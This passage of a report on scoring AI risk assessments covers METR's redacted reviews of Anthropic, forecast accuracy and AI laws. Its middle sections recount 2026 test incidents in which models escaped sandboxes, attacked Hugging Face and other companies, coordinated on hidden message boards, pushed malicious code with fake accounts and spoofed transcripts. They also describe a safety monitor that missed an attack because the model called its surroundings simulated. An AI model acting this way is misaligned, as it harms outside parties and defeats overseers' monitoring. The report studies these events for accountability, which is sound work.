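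Part of the disagreement was about how Anthropic had presented its own estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

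An invented example illustrates how much the public wording could leave out. Suppose a company's best estimate is 1.9 and its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. It should then see a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. If it reports 40%, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²). If it flatly denies that the figure is above two, which amounts to a probability of zero, its expected score is 0.40. A track record made from public documents would therefore score Anthropic on a more confident claim than it seems to have believed, which might encourage companies to publish their uncertainty.

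### Redactions, edits and a veto

Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish, and the terms differed from one review to the next.

For the pilot report, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what the company had cut from the public version. METR found the cuts small and reasonable. They mainly protected details of how Anthropic trains its models, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions behind the assessment, but could not publish the answers.

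Anthropic had more influence over the wording in system cards. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the September summary on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR also depended on Anthropic for most of its evidence, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran few tests of its own and had access to the model for ten business days.

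Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the October review of the misalignment section. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes, which did not affect their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

The November reviews had better terms. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and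 it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The review with the harshest terms had nothing redacted. The November review had more generous terms, but most of its best evidence was redacted because METR had seen far more confidential material. A duty to publish past judgements would not solve this problem. Outsiders could record that METR thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed, but they could not examine most of its reasons. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so the redactions matter more, because other researchers might have read the evidence differently.

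A veto is worse for a track record than redaction, because readers can't tell that a blocked review is missing. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, seven of them favourable, and the company blocks two of the other three. The public sees eight reviews and concludes that the evaluator agrees with the company 88% of the time, not 70%. METR accepted Anthropic's view of the level of risk in October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026. There is no sign that Anthropic blocked a less favourable review, but as long as it can, METR's record of agreement is weaker evidence than it would be without the veto.

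### OpenAI, Google and the missing summary

OpenAI and Google also assess their models before release, but neither publishes a judgement equivalent to Anthropic's rating of the risk from the company as a whole. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a named level, such as "High" for AI self-improvement, and Google's framework provides for a safety case before deployment. A reader therefore can't compare "below High" at OpenAI with "very low" at Anthropic to tell which company was more confident or more accurate.

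An outside assessor can ask every company the same question, as METR did for all three companies and Meta in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, close to the date of Anthropic's two February ratings. METR reported that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. If METR repeats the exercise on the same terms, it will have the start of a record that covers several companies.

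A summary of a laboratory's track record would compare its past risk ratings with what happened afterwards. Anthropic has made two commitments that come close to this. In February it said that future risk reports would look back on its main decisions and its progress with safeguards. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also begins a yearly review of how far the company has fulfilled its charter, and in it Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Both exercises measure progress, but a company can carry out every plan on time and still have rated its risks wrongly, as Anthropic did with its biological filters. The model-by-model assessments at OpenAI and Google are not such summaries either, so anyone who wants to know how often a laboratory's ratings proved accurate has to count from the old reports.

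## The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents as a check on earlier assessments

Anthropic's risk ratings are about catastrophes, so the best available check on them is a smaller event that tests the same assumptions. Several such events happened in 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests, and models being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to.

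### What the models did

Most of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To find out what a model can do, developers run these tests without the filters that normally stop it from helping with hacking. This is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

The largest known incident happened at OpenAI in July. Agents stuck on very hard exercises got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

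OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic announced three incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unnamed research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

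Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the one at Meta, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

AISI's own incident lasted from July 25 to 28. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and did not tell them to avoid using it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In 122 attempts at two exercises, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the incident report quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no resulting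 harm.

### The earlier assessments beside the events

METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 shortly before the model's release in June. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The table lists this judgment and Anthropic's own ratings alongside the incidents.

| Model | Published assessment | Incident |
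|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, February: sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" | An early version broke into third parties' systems in January |
| Opus 4.7 | No rating mainly about this model. Anthropic, April, on Mythos Preview: "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Attacked a real company in four test runs |
| Mythos 5 | METR, June: probably unable to automate long research projects | Published a malicious package; later attempted the attack in AISI's test |
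| Research model | None that outsiders can match to it | Broke into a real company's application, then stopped |

None of these assessments is clearly wrong. The ratings are about catastrophic harm, and nothing close to a catastrophe happened. METR judged what Mythos 5 could do, while the incidents mainly showed what it would do. Anthropic also stresses that the models kept to their assigned task, worked alone and never tried to hide their actions.

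Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company identified two kinds of misbehaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic pointed out that it had described milder forms of both in its system cards. Fable 5, for example, had found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' credentials. Anthropic deserves some credit, because a careful reader could have learned what kind of misbehaviour to expect, though not how serious it could become. If a system card lists a fault without estimating how bad it could get, later events can't prove the card wrong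 about severity.

The company also explained that its tests had missed the problem because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

One of Anthropic's training decisions had probably made the problem worse. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

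The incidents also tested a safeguard from the August risk report more directly. Anthropic uses AI monitors to review records of its models' actions, and it ran part of this system on the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the attack. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to judge that nothing was wrong. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The system would have caught the other two incidents tested. These results are better evidence about the argument behind the "low" rating than the absence of a catastrophe is, and Anthropic published them less than four weeks after the rating.

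For OpenAI, the most relevant earlier judgement comes from METR. OpenAI had kept the main model in the Hugging Face attack internal, and its published conclusion about GPT-5.6 concerns a different ability, AI self-improvement. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI's internal agents in February and March, assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", roughly a group of agents running without the developer's permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it very hard to stop.

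The July events fit this judgement well. OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a hidden message board and gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, but OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day it noticed. They are not a strict test of the judgement, because OpenAI trained the research model in May and June, after the period METR assessed, and because a claim qualified with "plausibly" is hard to refute.

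OpenAI's security team made its own judgement, which proved wrong within days. On July 5 it began responding to an outage that agents had caused in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By July 8 agents had regained access to the internet and set up a new message board. A duty to publish past judgements might not cover this decision, because it was an operational choice that OpenAI had not announced as an assessment.

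### How Anthropic changed its account

On July 30 Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The company reasoned that the models had been misinformed about the internet connection and had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of the exercise.

A month later, Anthropic had moved to a middle position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On September 9, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

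Two experiments on Mythos 5 help explain the change. In one, researchers took the computer output the model had seen during the attack and showed it, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of one. It could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so much less often once committed to its plan.

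In the other experiment, researchers replayed parts of the attack with stronger hints that the targets were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to write that the targets might be real, but it kept acting against them about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

Other conclusions from July changed. Anthropic had been encouraged that its newest model, the unnamed research model, stopped on its own. When researchers replayed that run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck. In July, Anthropic had named Opus 4.7 as the only model that kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real, but by September Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. Further tests did confirm July's claim that the hacking filters on Anthropic's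 public models would have blocked all three incidents announced that month.

The July suggestion that more advanced models behave better has mixed support. In simulations of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. But the figures for the older Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were 21%, 22% and 39%. The newest models did much better than Mythos 5 but not clearly better than the older Opus models, although Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank models precisely.

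AISI and Anthropic published separate reviews of the AISI incident on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Anyone scoring Anthropic's claims about its newer models would have to settle that question first.

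AISI's researchers also recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, a rule that would have prevented Anthropic's July mistake. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

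Anthropic's September document is a good example of a retrospective review. It states the old conclusion, explains what was wrong with it and gives the new evidence. Anthropic also released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of the analysis. It corrected two factual errors the next day. Like the budget forecaster's yearly report, the document identifies specific faults that the organisation can fix.

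These incidents also show why keeping a track record is difficult. Describing an outcome takes judgement, and the company being assessed may be the one describing it. For about a month, the public record described them mainly as operational failures, so a reviewer relying on it would have given the incidents little weight as evidence against Anthropic's judgements about its models.

### An incident in January that nobody found until August

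The fourth Anthropic incident took place in January 2026, before Anthropic's February rating of Opus 4.6 and METR's March review of that rating. METR (2026) drew on public sources, its own tests and unpublished material from Anthropic. None of this evidence covered the break-in, because Anthropic didn't find it until August.

Anthropic's July search had covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff found them while gathering material for METR, so preparing for an outside investigation helped uncover the incident before that investigation had produced any findings. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

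The break-in has little bearing on whether the February rating was reasonable given what Anthropic knew. It matters more to whether Anthropic had looked hard enough, because the evidence was already in the test records. It is also somewhat unclear whether the incident applies to the rating, since Anthropic rated the finished Opus 4.6 and an early version carried out the attack.

A track record therefore needs at least three dates for each outcome.

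| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | August, by Anthropic | September 9 |
| Anthropic's other three | April or later | July 24, by Anthropic | July 30 |
| Hugging Face attack | July 9–13 | By Hugging Face; traced by OpenAI on July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| AISI test | July 25–28 | July, by AISI | August 4 |

By its July announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Hugging Face did notice the breach of its systems, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it did not know who was responsible. If Hugging Face had not noticed, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate, and Anthropic might not have searched its records when it did.

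Outsiders could add details after a company disclosed an incident. Hakan's newsletter *Edition 14* (2026) describes how someone called Boyd, apparently within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, identified the PyPI package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. PyPI's security systems had removed the package within an hour of publication, but the removal did not reveal where it came from.

Even a willing company can miss rare events if it checks only some of its records, so an assessor that checks fewer of them will tend to have a cleaner track record. Anthropic admits that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the fact. Suppose a company checks a random tenth of its runs and recognises every attack it sees. It has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of finding at least one of six bad runs, the number Anthropic found in July. If an incident happened in a single run, as three of Anthropic's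 four did, the chance of finding it is 10%.

By the time AISI reported its incident, it had also scanned about 40,000 of its own past test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It conceded that the agents had acted "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", The Record reports, and that its test design choices had partly enabled this behaviour.

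### Whether OpenAI knew for months

OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, the same month the attack took place, so the evidence does not support the claim that it knew about the attack for months before disclosing it. On July 17, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off on July 19, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day.

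OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its timeline dates the first message between agents to May 12 and the first unauthorised internet access to May 26. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI staff, speaking at a security conference in August, traced the origins to May 7. One internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

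Some OpenAI staff knew about related behaviour roughly six weeks before the attack and eight weeks before the company's first public statement. "Months" more accurately describes how long the behaviour had been going on than how long staff had known about it. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Those signals point to a serious weakness in its internal monitoring, but they do not show that it concealed the attack.

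In September, Fortune (2026) reported a separate case in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when it received the report. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer. Outsiders do not know when OpenAI learned of the wiki incident, so they cannot tell whether it delayed disclosure.

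### The outside investigations

METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. METR's team spent six unpaid days at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. TechSpot notes that the researchers were limited in what they could establish about earlier training incidents and the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The public therefore relies on OpenAI's account most heavily for the warnings in May.

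The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Anthropic saw no such concealment in its four incidents, but its searches relied on transcripts. A record of outcomes compiled that way would be unreliable if models learned to falsify transcripts.

By September 9 METR had also signed an agreement to investigate the four Anthropic incidents. The initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. For its October review of Anthropic's misalignment rating, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's own risk report, so that review cannot replace the investigation's findings.

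## Capability estimates and forecasts that were later checked

It may take years to find out whether a rating of catastrophic risk was accurate. Claims about what a model can do are quicker to check, because anyone with access can test the same model again, and a forecast for next year can be checked next year. The best-known claims of this kind are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the length of the tasks each new model can complete. Several groups have also graded past predictions about AI progress.

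### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. The model itself usually finishes several times faster.

To measure human times, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

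Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Actual results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

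These estimates suit a track record because each has a date, a number and an error range, and METR publishes its data and code. METR also logs changes on the page, including its correction of a statistical mistake in March 2026. But METR warns that the record is incomplete. In the summer of 2026, for example, the page had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR's policy is to publish every estimate it can stand behind once the model is public, so the gaps are probably due more to a shortage of staff time than to a wish to hide anything.

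METR's time-horizon estimates have very wide error ranges, as METR stressed in a January 2026 note on the method's limits. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Hardly any later measurement could have contradicted an estimate with so wide an interval.

### The 2026 revision and the case of GPT-5

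METR published its first trend in March 2025, estimating that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days per doubling, but recent growth looked faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the period since 2024.

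Much of that acceleration came from changes to the test. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for most newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would explain part of the revision. It handled this well by publishing the old and new estimates side by side.

Only 14 of the 33 models in the old data got a new estimate, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Nobody can use the better test to check the old estimates for the withdrawn models.

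GPT-5 had the largest upward revision, from 138 minutes to 214. If a company's safety policy had set a limit of three hours, GPT-5 would have been under it in August 2025 and over it in January 2026, although the model was the same. The tasks had changed, and so had the software that runs the tests and gives the model its tools and prompts. But the new figure fell within the old interval of 68 to 281 minutes, so the two estimates didn't strictly contradict each other.

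A change of software alone could change a model's estimated horizon. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with METR's previous system and 78 minutes with the new one, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Both models did significantly better across the tasks with the old system, which METR takes as evidence that they were sensitive to the set-up, including the prompts. An evaluator who had used only the new system would have underestimated both models.

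The GPT-5 case is a weaker example than one in which an evaluator says outright that a model lacks a dangerous ability and a later test finds that it has one. Public examples of such clear reversals are hard to find. This may be because evaluators rarely make this mistake, or because few people keep testing a model after its successor comes out.

### Projections and later measurements

Forecasts of METR's measurements have been both too high and too low. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. METR had just measured GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours.

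A few months later the error ran the other way. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast for the end of the year with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The next month METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. (She works at METR.)

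In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a summary of press reports on METR's latest update, Faisal (2026) writes that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week is 40 hours, that is at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her revised guess. Her revision may therefore prove less accurate than her January forecast, but it is for the end of December, and METR's new tasks differ from the ones she had in mind.

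The growth estimates can be checked similarly. The table extends each of METR's trends by a year from the revised horizon for Opus 4.5, which was five hours and 20 minutes in late 2025.

| Trend in the January 2026 revision | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

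The middle projection is closest to 40 hours, but this is weak evidence about which trend was right, because the starting point is so uncertain. The slowest trend gives 44 hours if it starts from the top of the error range for Opus 4.5, and the fastest gives 49 hours if it starts from the bottom.

Some forecasts don't give a clear date by which they can be judged wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. Faisal reports a current doubling time of 3.6 months, which shows little sign of a slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

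People also misremember old estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months, although it had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the old test had become too easy for models. According to Cotra, it had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model can do nearly every task on a test, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability. In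 May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Faisal reports that the human completion times in the new test are mostly estimates, because paying an expert to spend weeks on a task is expensive. Even in January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. The hours in a time horizon are therefore partly METR's own judgement.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. A forecast of the growth rate is therefore safer to score than a forecast that some model will reach a horizon of 40 hours.

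Growth in time horizons may not match growth in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. AI models found two-minute and 30-minute tasks almost equally hard. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

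The November update also includes open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. None was good enough for METR to use. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The staff's scores are harder to recheck than a program's result, because their idea of a useful evaluation may change as models improve. To recheck the scores, the same graders would have to mark old and new answers together without knowing which were which.

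Even an accurate time horizon can mislead people about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at OpenAI and Google data on real tasks inside each company. AI completed 80% of tasks that were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes long at Google, according to Faisal. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart for comparable models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

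It would be unfair to attribute an error of that size to METR, because Naam inferred the horizons from a general index of benchmark scores and METR says plainly that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work. The gap is better evidence against forecasters who used the chart to predict when AI could do whole jobs.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, is one of the most detailed such forecasts. It describes how AI might automate AI research and then advance very quickly. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first year with events up to the end of 2025. It found that progress on the quantitative measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

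One of those measures was SWE-bench, a test of programming skill. In August 2025 a commenter in the discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, wrote that the *AI 2027* scenario needed a score of 85% that month. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario was published and had since reached 75%. It had risen 11 of the expected 21 points, or 52% of the predicted pace. Because *AI 2027* gave a number and a month, an outsider could check the forecast before its authors did.

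With the 65% figure, the authors admitted that their scenario ran too fast, which makes the figure more believable than if they had given themselves a pass. But it combines very different measures in one number and gives no credit or penalty for how confident they were. They did badly on how much AI speeds up programmers, for example, partly because their estimate of the starting point was too high. In reply to a reader, the project suggested that this grade was arguably too harsh.

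The authors had more discretion in grading claims without numbers. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the project concluded that the real lead was closer to zero to two months. A reader asked how the project could grade this without saying which company was ahead.

The project also judged its forecast about biological weapons to be on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to stricter safety levels. Another reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that its models needed them. The project had treated a precaution as evidence that the capability existed. Anyone scoring forecasts about AI risk could make the same mistake, since the companies' own assessments are often the only outcomes available.

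Deciding what counts as a success is a problem even in longer records. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded all 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a 48% success rate if only full hits count and 57% with half credit for partial ones. Publishing every forecast with its verdict prevents the authors from quietly dropping the failures. But readers would need a probability for each forecast to judge whether 48% is good, because that rate would be impressive for ten-to-one long shots and poor for near certainties.

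### Experts, superforecasters and a simple rule

Organisers can avoid part of the self-grading problem by collecting and scoring other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The tournament's 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had outcomes by the time it was written.

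Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

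The averages are 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, their Brier scores are about 0.58 and 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. However, the four misses are close to one mistake counted four times, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed on every row.

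The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend. An AI assessor's score would also need to be compared with simple rules like these, because an assessor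 who predicts that each new model will be somewhat better than the last will usually be right.

The institute also tested whether people with good short-term records held different views on the risk of human extinction and other disasters, and found no significant correlation. The test used only 38 questions, and the next large group of questions cannot be checked until 2030. The participants were outside forecasters, who lacked the access to models that a laboratory or METR may have. But on this evidence, an assessor could predict next year's time horizon very well and still be no better than its rivals at judging whether the risk of a catastrophe is "low".

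## What AI laws and auditing proposals ask of assessors

The companies and forecasters who reviewed their old AI judgements in 2025 and 2026 mostly did so voluntarily. Laws now require large AI developers to publish some of their risk assessments and to report some accidents to a government. But none of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires anyone to report how often past assessments proved right, whereas the SEC's rules require this for credit ratings.

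### Five sets of rules

California was the first US state to pass such a law, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final version of New York's RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write further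 rules.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). These developers will have to hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most powerful models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that disclosures under the AI Act go to regulators, whereas California makes companies publish theirs.

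The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a two-page set of promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It creates no legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

| Rules | Must companies publish judgements? | Must they keep them available? | Must they update them when new evidence undermines them? | Must they report past accuracy? |
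|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, in summary, when they release a model | No set period online; companies keep unredacted originals for five years | Not the published summaries | No |
| New York | Yes, in transparency reports | Similar to California | Similar to California | No |
| Illinois | Yes, plus a redacted audit report | Companies keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five more years | No, but an auditor checks compliance every year | No |
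| EU code | Mostly to the regulator, with public summaries where necessary | Ten years, in the company's files | Yes, in a report to the regulator | No |
| White House accord | No stated duty | No stated duty | No stated duty, but companies promise to fix faults that auditors find | No |

### What California makes companies publish

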